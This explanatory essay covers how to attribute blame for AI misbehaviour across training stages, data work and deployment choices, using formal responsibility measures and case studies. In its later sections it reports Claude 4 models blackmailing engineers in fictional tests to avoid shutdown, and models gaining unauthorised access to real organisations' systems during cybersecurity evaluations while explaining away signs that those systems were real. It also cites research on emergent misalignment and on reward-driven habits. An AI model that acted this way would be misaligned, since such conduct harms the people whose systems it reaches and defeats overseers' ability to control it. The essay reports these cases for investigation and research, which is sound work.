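S is a group of contributors that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the outcome with only that group present. The sum runs over every such group. The factorials count the orders in which the members of S come before i and all the other contributors come after.

Shapley values are the only method of dividing a total that meets three conditions, according to a theorem restated by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. The method distributes the whole total, treats contributors with equal effects equally, and never lowers a contributor's share when everything that contributor adds stays the same or grows. In this example, the first two conditions are enough to determine the answer, because the two stages have identical numbers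 and must each get half of 38. The 19 is a result of this sharing rule, and it is the same for two chatbots that need different repairs. Fixing one stage almost solves the problem when the harm requires both, but achieves nothing when either is enough to cause it.

The condition of equal treatment is also open to challenge. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), a paper on explaining a model's predictions, drops it so that analysts can give more weight to orders that fit what they know about causes. For training stages, analysts could give all the weight to the order in which the stages happened. If the harm requires both stages, fine-tuning would then get 2 points and reinforcement learning 36. If either stage is enough, fine-tuning would get 38 and reinforcement learning none.

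Developers who test a model after each stage and note how the rate changes are using the actual order of training. Suppose the harm requires both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They measure a rate of 2% before either stage, 4% after fine-tuning and 40% after reinforcement learning, and naturally suspect the reinforcement learning team. Yet with the same reward signal and no fine-tuning, the rate would have been 4%. The test results are accurate, but they make the team that trained the model last look responsible for the combined effect of both stages.

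Like the ranking of stages, Shapley values depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between stages. Suppose reinforcement learning took place in two rounds, and fine-tuning alone or either round alone would have been enough to produce the full 40%. Counting the rounds as separate stages splits the effect equally among three stages instead of two, so fine-tuning's share drops from 19 points to 12.7 even though the training is the same. A full calculation also needs the outcome for every combination of stages, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from four with two stages to 1,024 with ten.

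### When later training reverses an effect

Assigning each stage a share of the effect can also hide a change in the effect's direction. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for toxic posts. They trained two models for each mixture and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. After pretraining, they trained some models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the better one.

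| Pretraining data | Toxicity without DPO | Toxicity with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 |

The 4chan text raised toxicity by about 8 points without DPO but lowered it by about 11 with DPO. Li and colleagues found evidence that models trained on more toxic text had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which they think made toxicity easier to suppress in later training.

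The Shapley value of the 4chan text is the average of +8.1 and −11.4, or about −1.7 points. The text had a large effect in both cases, but in opposite directions, so the average misleadingly suggests that it hardly mattered. An investigator who looked only at the pretrained model would criticise whoever left the toxic text in, while one who looked only at the finished model might praise them. Whether criticism or praise is fair depends partly on whether the person who left the text in knew what the later stage would be. Here the four original numbers are more useful than any division of the effect between stages.

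### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Computer scientists have also tried to define responsibility for cases in which many people contribute to one outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter could have changed the result, yet it seems wrong to say that none of them contributed. Their solution is to count how many other votes would have to change before one voter's choice became decisive:

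degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed. After an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch to make it 6–5, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, N is zero for everyone in the majority, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they measure how close each contributor came to being decisive. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

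The definition requires a yes-or-no outcome, so suppose that a chatbot fails if more than 10% of its answers are unsafe. When the failure requires both stages, each has a degree of 1. When either stage is enough, each has a degree of 1/2, because the developer would have to remove one before the other became decisive. The degrees of 1/2 improve on the leave-one-out effects of zero, because an engineer would know from them that both stages are backup causes of the same failure and that repairing only one won't be enough.

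Like a Shapley value, the degree of responsibility depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes. If each must cast all their votes together, the larger voter always decides the result and the smaller has no responsibility. If the larger voter can split their votes four to four, that one change could make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Similarly, a labelling firm may be one contributor or hundreds, depending on whether the analyst counts the company or its workers.

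The size of a person's contribution doesn't affect their degree of responsibility either. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses, and both people get the same degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights for such cases, and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

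They define blame separately, because it depends on what a person knew. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each man's degree of blame is 1/10, because as far as he knew, he had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot. More generally, a person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

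Suppose the fine-tuning engineer saw a 5% chance that her run would be decisive in making the chatbot fail. Her degree of blame is 0.05. But she had not read a quality report in her inbox that described the missing warnings, and anyone who had read it would have put the chance at 60%. Her degree of blame is 0.6 if we judge her by what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor is unaware of a drug's well-documented side effects, and note that legal theories differ over whether to use what the person knew, what they should have known, or what they knew afterwards. The formula works with any of these, so whoever applies it has to choose between 0.05 and 0.6.

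### What else the person could have done

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and said that a moral judgement needs both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added them. For each alternative, they work out how much less likely the bad outcome would have been, and reduce that figure if the alternative was costly:

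blameworthiness = drop in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

N controls how much cost counts as an excuse, and it must be larger than the cost of any available action. For example, a man gets little blame for failing to save someone if he could only have done so by giving up his own life. A person's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest of the degrees calculated for each alternative they had.

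Suppose a reasonable person would have put the chance of an unsafe release at 30% if the engineer started the run as planned, 10% if she first reported her doubts about the conversations, and 25% if she refused to start the run, because a colleague would probably have started it instead. Reporting carries a burden of 1 unit, for the time and awkwardness involved, and refusing carries a burden of 8, because she might lose her job. With N set to 10, her blameworthiness is 0.20 × 0.9, or 0.18, for not reporting and 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, for not refusing. Her overall blameworthiness is the higher figure, 0.18, which is for not reporting her doubts rather than for starting the run.

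This is closer to an ordinary judgement of fault than the attribution result is. It can also assign too little blame across a whole group. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who together exhaust the stock. Each expects the others to overfish and can reasonably say that holding back would have changed nothing, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness. As a group, they could have avoided the collapse, so their degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Employees who all expect someone else to run an unsafe stage are in the same position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

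### Dividing blame over a series of decisions

Triantafyllou and colleagues study groups that pursue a shared goal over many steps, where earlier decisions change the situation for later ones. They take the gap between the group's actual result and the best possible one, and ask how to divide it among the members as blame. One option is to blame each member for the improvement they could have achieved alone. In a test with four members who all made the wrong choice, the total blame exceeded the gap when one correct choice would have been enough. When the group needed two correct choices, no member got any blame, because none of them could have improved the result alone.

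Shapley values always added up to exactly the whole gap, but they can give someone more blame for doing better. In another test, one member could override a colleague's mistakes but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under Shapley values, this member's blame was not at its lowest when they acted on an accurate picture of the colleague.

In an invented example, a chatbot is scored out of 100 for answers that are both safe and useful, and it scores 40 because of bad fine-tuning data. The reinforcement learning team can raise the score to 60, the highest possible with that data, by training the chatbot to refuse most questions about medicines. With good fine-tuning data, the chatbot would score 100 without the refusals but 60 with them. The Shapley method gives the reinforcement learning team 10 points of blame if it leaves the chatbot alone and 20 if it adds the refusals. The team's blame doubles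 because it adapted to another team's mistake, even though doing so improved the product.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. A method can't satisfy all of the following conditions:

- It distributes the whole gap.
- It treats members with equal effects equally.
- It gives no blame to members who make no difference.
- It never increases a member's blame for a choice that leaves the group's result the same or better, if nobody else changes what they do.

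Their own method, average participation, keeps a weaker form of the last condition and distributes less than the whole gap. A developer that wants to encourage people to repair each other's mistakes should be willing to leave some blame unassigned.

They add the condition that nobody should get more blame merely because the investigator is unsure what people did. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In their tests, putting a best guess into the Shapley formula typically gave someone too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They therefore calculate the lowest share of blame for each member that fits the evidence. In the chatbot case, missing records from the labelling firm should not increase the share of the engineer whose logs survived.

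### Where the standard of conduct comes in

Each measure has a use, provided that someone supplies the right inputs.

| Measure | Good for | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | Predicting what removing one stage would do | The alternative course of events |
| Shapley value | Sharing out a total, such as a repair budget | The list of contributors and the weight of each order |
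| Degree of responsibility | Finding backup causes | Which changes count as possible |
| Degree of blame | Allowing for uncertainty before the event | What the person knew or should have known |
| Blameworthiness | Comparing an action with the other options | The options, their costs and the probabilities |
| Average participation | Sharing blame without distributing more than the total | What the best possible decisions would have been |

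None of these measures establishes fault by itself, because none sets a standard of reasonable conduct. The leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value do not measure conduct and can be calculated just as well for a stage, a dataset or a faulty computer chip. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare people's decisions with the best possible ones, and most people who fall short of that standard have done nothing wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner come closest, but the 0.18 depends on what a reasonable engineer would have expected and how much risk to her job she should have accepted, and choosing those values is already most of the judgement about fault.

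The engineer's 0.5 points depend on a similar choice. The comparison was with another competent team given the same conversations, on the assumption that a competent team would have used them. If competent engineers normally read a sample before a training run and send bad examples back, the other team's chatbot might have given unsafe advice in about 3% of its answers, and the difference would be 9 points.

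## Tracing the data and labelling choices behind a stage

Suppose retraining has confirmed that the labelling guideline caused most of the pharmacy chatbot's unsafe advice. The investigator now has to find out how that guideline came about. The first step is to list the features of the stage that made a difference, such as the guideline, the source of the examples, the reward or the length of the run. A feature belongs on the list if changing it alone changes the behaviour. For each one, the investigator asks:

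1. Who chose it? This means the decision owner, who had the authority to make, change or refuse the choice, and who may not be the person who carried it out.
2. What did they know at the time, and what could they easily have found out?
3. What alternatives did they have, and what would each have cost?
4. Who else could have refused the choice or sent the work back?

If the decision owner was following someone else's instructions, the investigator asks the same questions about those instructions. In the pharmacy case, these questions lead from the engineer to the labelling firm, then to the product team, and perhaps to a manager who wanted shorter answers. Every answer needs a date, because people often learn of a problem between one decision and the next.

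### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed public example of such a trace. The company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first noticed this in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1 and users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include the word "goblin". They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

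The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found most of it in "Nerdy", a user-selectable personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so these were about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, but that was only part of the reason. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that mentioned neither. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

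That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other. It also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, so the more often a model mentions goblins, the more often they appear in later training data. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

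OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, to avoid such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, published by The Decoder, reproduces the instruction.

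### What blaming fine-tuning would miss

OpenAI published no estimates of each training stage's effect. If an attribution tool had found that supervised fine-tuning increased GPT-5.5's goblin mentions, the result would probably have been correct. It would have pointed engineers to data that needed filtering, but not to the earlier choices in this table. The alternatives in the table are inferred, mostly from what OpenAI did later.

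| Choice | What OpenAI knew at the time | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Use this reward for the Nerdy style | It did not know that the reward favoured creature words | Compare scores for outputs with and without distinctive words |
| Leave the habit alone in November | "Goblin" had risen by 175%, for unknown reasons | Look for the cause then |
| Reuse model outputs as fine-tuning data | Some staff knew of the rise, but perhaps not those who prepared the data | Search the data for words whose use had jumped |

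An attribution result for GPT-5.5 covers only the updates made during GPT-5.5's own training. It would show any effect the reward had through earlier models as an effect of the fine-tuning data. A manager who blamed the fine-tuning team might have had the data filtered but left the reward in place, and the reward would have produced more goblin references for the next model. OpenAI doesn't report whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning also used the reward, so even the share due to fine-tuning is unknown.

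The fine-tuning team may still be partly at fault. If its members had seen the November figures, they had some reason to search their data for goblins. OpenAI does not say who made each choice, who had seen the figures or who could have objected. Its account is enough to repair the models, but an internal investigator would need those names, and the relevant dates, before judging anyone.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

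A reward can strengthen a habit that its designers never considered. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω (omega) is the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if ω is higher on average for answers with the trait than for answers without it. If 10% of answers mention goblins and an update makes each of those 1.2 times as likely, the share rises to 12% and the covariance is 0.02. The covariance would be the same whether training rewarded the goblins themselves or something that often came with them, such as a playful tone.

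Soubki and Tan's team tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from a user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model went on to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Whoever decided how often the suggestions were right therefore shaped the outcome as much as whoever wrote the reward.

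Side effects like these are hard to predict in detail. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares ways to predict how training a model on one trait will change its others. The best method was to assume that the model would change as other models had after the same training. For supervised fine-tuning, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual changes. It would therefore be unfair to expect the designer of the Nerdy reward to have predicted goblins. It is more reasonable to ask whether anyone was monitoring for unexpected changes in the model's language, and what they did when they found one.

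### Problems that begin with data work

OpenAI could compare rewards, outputs and fine-tuning data because it had all of them. Investigators often have much less to work with. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa between May and July 2020. They worked in fields such as healthcare, farming and road safety. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes growing harm later in a project, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

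| Source of the cascade | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions differed from the training data | 54.7% | Weather moved the cameras that detected traffic violations |
| Developers lacked knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model for predicting poaching used data that left out most attacks |
| Data collectors had different incentives | 32.1% | A health worker earned the same however good the data was |
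| Organisations did not document data for each other | 20.8% | Undocumented format changes cost a robotics team four months of data |

Some cascades took two or three years to appear, almost always after the model was in use. By then, an investigator may find no record of how the data was collected. The trace should also continue past the person who entered the data. In the health worker's case, someone else had set the pay and added data entry to an already full job. The findings come from the recollections of a small sample, recruited partly through personal contacts, and they predate today's chatbots. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a chatbot developer, but the four sources are still a useful checklist.

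Labellers can also pick up a bias from their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that crowdworkers had helped to write after reading instructions with examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, which also appeared in 60.5% of the data the workers produced. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the workers' questions began with "What is the name".

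Parmar and colleagues checked whether the pattern just suited the task by comparing data collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. Without examples, the pattern was much less common, which is good evidence that the instructions caused it. The pattern also affected the models. One of the smaller models, trained only on data with the pattern, averaged 55.9 on test questions that shared it and 42.2 on the rest.

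Most of these datasets consist of questions and answers, and the study measured simple word patterns, so it does not show how strongly a guideline affects people who write or judge chatbot answers. But it gives the pharmacy investigator a reason to read the guideline's sample answers as well as its rules. If every sample was short and confident, the product team may have taught the labellers to leave out warnings without telling them to.

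### Who rates the answers, and under what conditions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer decides which raters to keep and builds a reward from their judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of such judgements in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer could therefore change what the reward favours without any rater changing their answers. The inconsistent raters may not have been careless, since Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion on questions of value and make one up on the spot.

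Less is known about how working conditions affect the ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports public evidence of psychological strain among people doing content moderation and similar work, with high daily volumes, violent material and insecure contracts. There is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers, and the paper calls for audits. An investigator should therefore ask about workload and pay before attributing bad labels to careless workers or bad conditions.

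The developer may not have those records. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as saying that outside data work platforms were responsible for engaging and managing the workers on its projects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes teams that have tried other arrangements, including new pay structures, mental health support and better communication between engineers and annotators. A manager who says nothing could have been done about working conditions should have to explain why none of these would have worked.

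### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

A supplier's data can affect a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave on questions unrelated to coding. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o misbehaved on about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and the original model on none.

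The effect depends on how the fine-tuning team presents the data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which first reported the effect, found that models did not become broadly misaligned if the insecure code came with a harmless purpose, such as a lesson on security. So the same code could be safe in one team's training run and harmful in another's.

It also depends on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's test answers were then misaligned. The researchers used an attribution method to rank the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them, and retrained the model 12 times for each test.

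| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

Training on the least influential examples alone still produced a misaligned model, so those examples were harmful too. Removing them probably made the misalignment worse because the remaining examples were more harmful on average.

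When Paulo and colleagues ranked the same examples using other models, the rankings often disagreed. For bad advice about cars, most correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model agreed much better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. The researchers could not explain what made an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but only moderately.

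Damaging examples can look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored 939,343 examples from a public fine-tuning dataset by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. Removing the top 20% reduced the success rate of one kind of attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, which an ordinary content filter would be unlikely to reject. Other attribution methods could also miss such examples because, as Kowal and colleagues warn, a search based on a single answer tends to return training examples with similar wording.

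These findings limit what an influence score can show about a data supplier. The labelling firm can check whether its medical answers are correct and follow the guideline, but it usually can't test their effect on a model it has never used. A high score is weak evidence against the firm if its answers were correct and followed the guideline. The firm acted wrongly if it knowingly supplied incorrect answers as correct ones, even if they had no effect on the model.

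The fine-tuning team has the model and can test it. Results in 2025 showed that training on deliberately bad examples can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, so a team that has trained on such examples since then has had good reason to look for it. A team that trained on ordinary-looking data, or before the effect was known, had less reason to look.

### Traits that come from pretraining

Fine-tuning may also bring out something already in the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features in four models that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening one of these features in a model that had not been fine-tuned on harmful data made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most strongly, and found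 many stories and posts about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

This links the traits to a kind of text but does not prove that the text caused them. The developers' pretraining data was not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a similar collection. When they fine-tuned models on the human-written documents, the models became incoherent more often than misaligned. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did cause misalignment, in up to about 10% of the models' responses.

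A direct test has to change the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different texts about AI. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in invented situations.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, situations covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
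| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for the good action. Adding documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and part of it lasted. After identical later training, and with a prompt asking for safe behaviour, the model trained on those documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal with toxic text from 4chan. Whoever selects pretraining data can therefore affect behaviour that seems to come from a later stage, though not always in the expected direction.

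### Data that nobody included

A stage can also matter because of what its data left out. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, other training had done so, or the safety training had a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text.

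They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training was ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted on its own using software tools. Adding tools to the safety training reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tasks didn't require them. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A remedy can work without revealing the cause, but Kutasov and colleagues also found that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the first two explanations.

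Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as writing that its later training "wasn't making it worse" but was not making it better either. A stage effect near zero is not enough to clear the team that did the safety training, because comparing the actual stage with one that included tool use would show that the choice of data mattered a great deal. The team used chat data, which had been enough for earlier models that people used mainly for conversation. The investigator should therefore ask who knew that the new models would use tools, and whether that person could have changed the safety data.

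### Where to stop

If every choice has an earlier one behind it, tracing can seem endless and any stopping point may look arbitrary. The goblins can be traced to a reward, the reward to a decision to offer personalities, and the word "goblin" to centuries of folklore.

The search for fault can stop where no one had both a reason to check a choice and the power to change it. Science fiction writers who described murderous robots had no reason to consider how their stories would affect a future chatbot, and they had no say in whether a developer used those stories. The developer could filter its pretraining text or add to it. Whether it had a reason to check the text depends on when it made the choice, and that reason is stronger now than it was before experiments like those of Tice and colleagues.

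Sometimes the person who sees a problem can't fix it. A labeller may notice that the pharmacy guideline leaves no room for warnings but be unable to change it, while the product team could change it but never hears the complaint. The investigator should then ask who decided how labellers could report problems. If a manager sent complaints to a mailbox that nobody read, the same four questions apply to that decision.

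Warning signs that a competent person in that position would have noticed must count as a reason to check, even if the person actually in it missed them. Otherwise, a company could end every investigation by keeping its managers uninformed. The investigator should also record where each line of enquiry stopped and why, because an old message or test report may later show that someone did know.

Developers can correct for causes of misbehaviour that are too far back to help assign fault. Anthropic had no influence over what novelists wrote about AI, but it could generate new stories and train its models on them.

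## Tracing infrastructure, evaluation and release choices

Some choices don't change the model's parameters, so they have no stage effect. Engineers decide how to run the finished model, testers decide what to check, and managers decide when to launch it. Any of these decisions can cause or allow harm. The investigator can trace them with the same four questions as before, but nothing in an attribution result will prompt anyone to ask those questions.

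### Three faults on the servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models and return their answers.

| Bug | Began | Fixes began | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
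| Wrong server setting | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and errors in code |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | 4 September | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word |

The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and many more went to the wrong ones. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

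Once a user's request went to a wrong server, their follow-up messages usually went there too, so one person could get a series of poor answers while another noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to a wrong server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers the same models, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never rose above 0.18%.

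The faults produced several symptoms, affected several groups of users and began on several dates, whereas an engineer looking for a software bug expects one of each. Together they looked like a general decline, which is also what users would see if a company had quietly switched to a worse model. Anthropic felt it had to deny that it lowers quality when demand is high. Its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

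A stage score would have made the confusion worse. Suppose an engineer had given an attribution tool one of the corrupted answers, an English paragraph with Thai characters in it. The tool would estimate how much each training stage had changed the log-probability of that text. It can do this for any text, including text the model would almost never produce on a working server, and one stage will always score highest. That stage might well be pretraining, where the model learned Thai. The estimate of pretraining's effect could be accurate, but the characters appeared because a faulty server had raised their probability after the model computed it.

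An investigator who looks in the right place can trace the compiler fault back through several engineering decisions. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, here Google's TPU. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The bug was in a fast but approximate method of finding the most probable words. Anthropic later switched to the exact method, after discovering that it no longer slowed the models down much. An investigator would want to know when the exact method became fast enough to use, and whether anyone had checked before August.

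Some outsiders thought the testing was the more serious weakness. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code.

### Three changes to a product

The second episode began in March and April 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Claude Code surrounds the model with software that controls how long the model reasons, how much of its earlier reasoning it can see, and what standing instructions it receives. The servers were not at fault. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic blamed three changes to this software.

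| Change | In force | Reason for it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits made the screen seem frozen | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | Resuming a session would cost less | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | The new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | Coding quality fell |

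These were different kinds of decision. The lower effort setting was a deliberate trade, made after internal tests showed slightly less intelligent results in much less time. The deletion bug was a programming error that got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find it. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing, but the tests were too narrow. Engineers later ran a broader set while removing the instructions one line at a time, and found that the instruction to be brief caused a 3% drop on one test.

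The dates could easily have led someone to blame the model. An engineer who suspected the effort setting would have seen complaints continue after 7 April, because the deletion bug was still active, and might have dropped a correct explanation. The instruction to be brief was introduced on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing the tool before and after that date was comparing different models as well as different instructions. Anthropic separated the two effects by also testing the instruction on the older Opus 4.6. The score dropped there too, and new training could not have been the cause because Opus 4.6 had not changed.

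Training did play a small part. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, and a stage score for wordiness might have correctly identified the stage that caused this. But the lower coding quality came from one of the remedies for the wordiness. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who blamed both the standing instructions and training that rewarded answers for sounding plausible and confident. A workaround improved the user's results, which supports the complaint about the instructions but doesn't test the theory about training.

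Before anyone calculates a stage effect, the engineers should keep the parameters fixed and change what surrounds them. Anthropic could do this quickly in April because its API, which lets programmers reach its models directly, was unaffected. In the pharmacy case, the engineers should say whether they asked their 100 questions through the pharmacy chain's website or directly to the model. Suppose they got 30 unsafe answers through the website and only 8 directly. The website may be adding an instruction to keep answers short, in which case the investigation should include whoever wrote it. Fine-tuning might still matter, perhaps by making the chatbot too ready to drop a warning when told to be brief, so the engineers should also try the instruction on the version that skipped fine-tuning.

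### A faulty test environment and a model that misbehaved

Evaluation choices can do harm when a test misses a problem or creates one, and Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents of 2026 involved both. Before releasing a model, the company measures how well the model can attack computer systems, using invented targets in an environment that should have no internet connection. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such tests.

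An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said both could have checked the connections and reviewed the records more carefully. Fortune (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular alone.

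Even on the July account, the open connection was only one of several choices. Anthropic had written the prompt, which did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company was asking its testing partners to replace statements such as "You do not have internet access" with instructions not to use it. If someone has left the connection open, such a statement is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake, but an instruction still applies.

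In September 2026, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that covered a fourth incident and revised the July diagnosis. Anthropic still treated the misconfiguration as a cause, but added two failures in the models' conduct. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that the systems it had reached were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Anthropic regretted basing strong claims about the models' beliefs "solely on what Claude said it believed".

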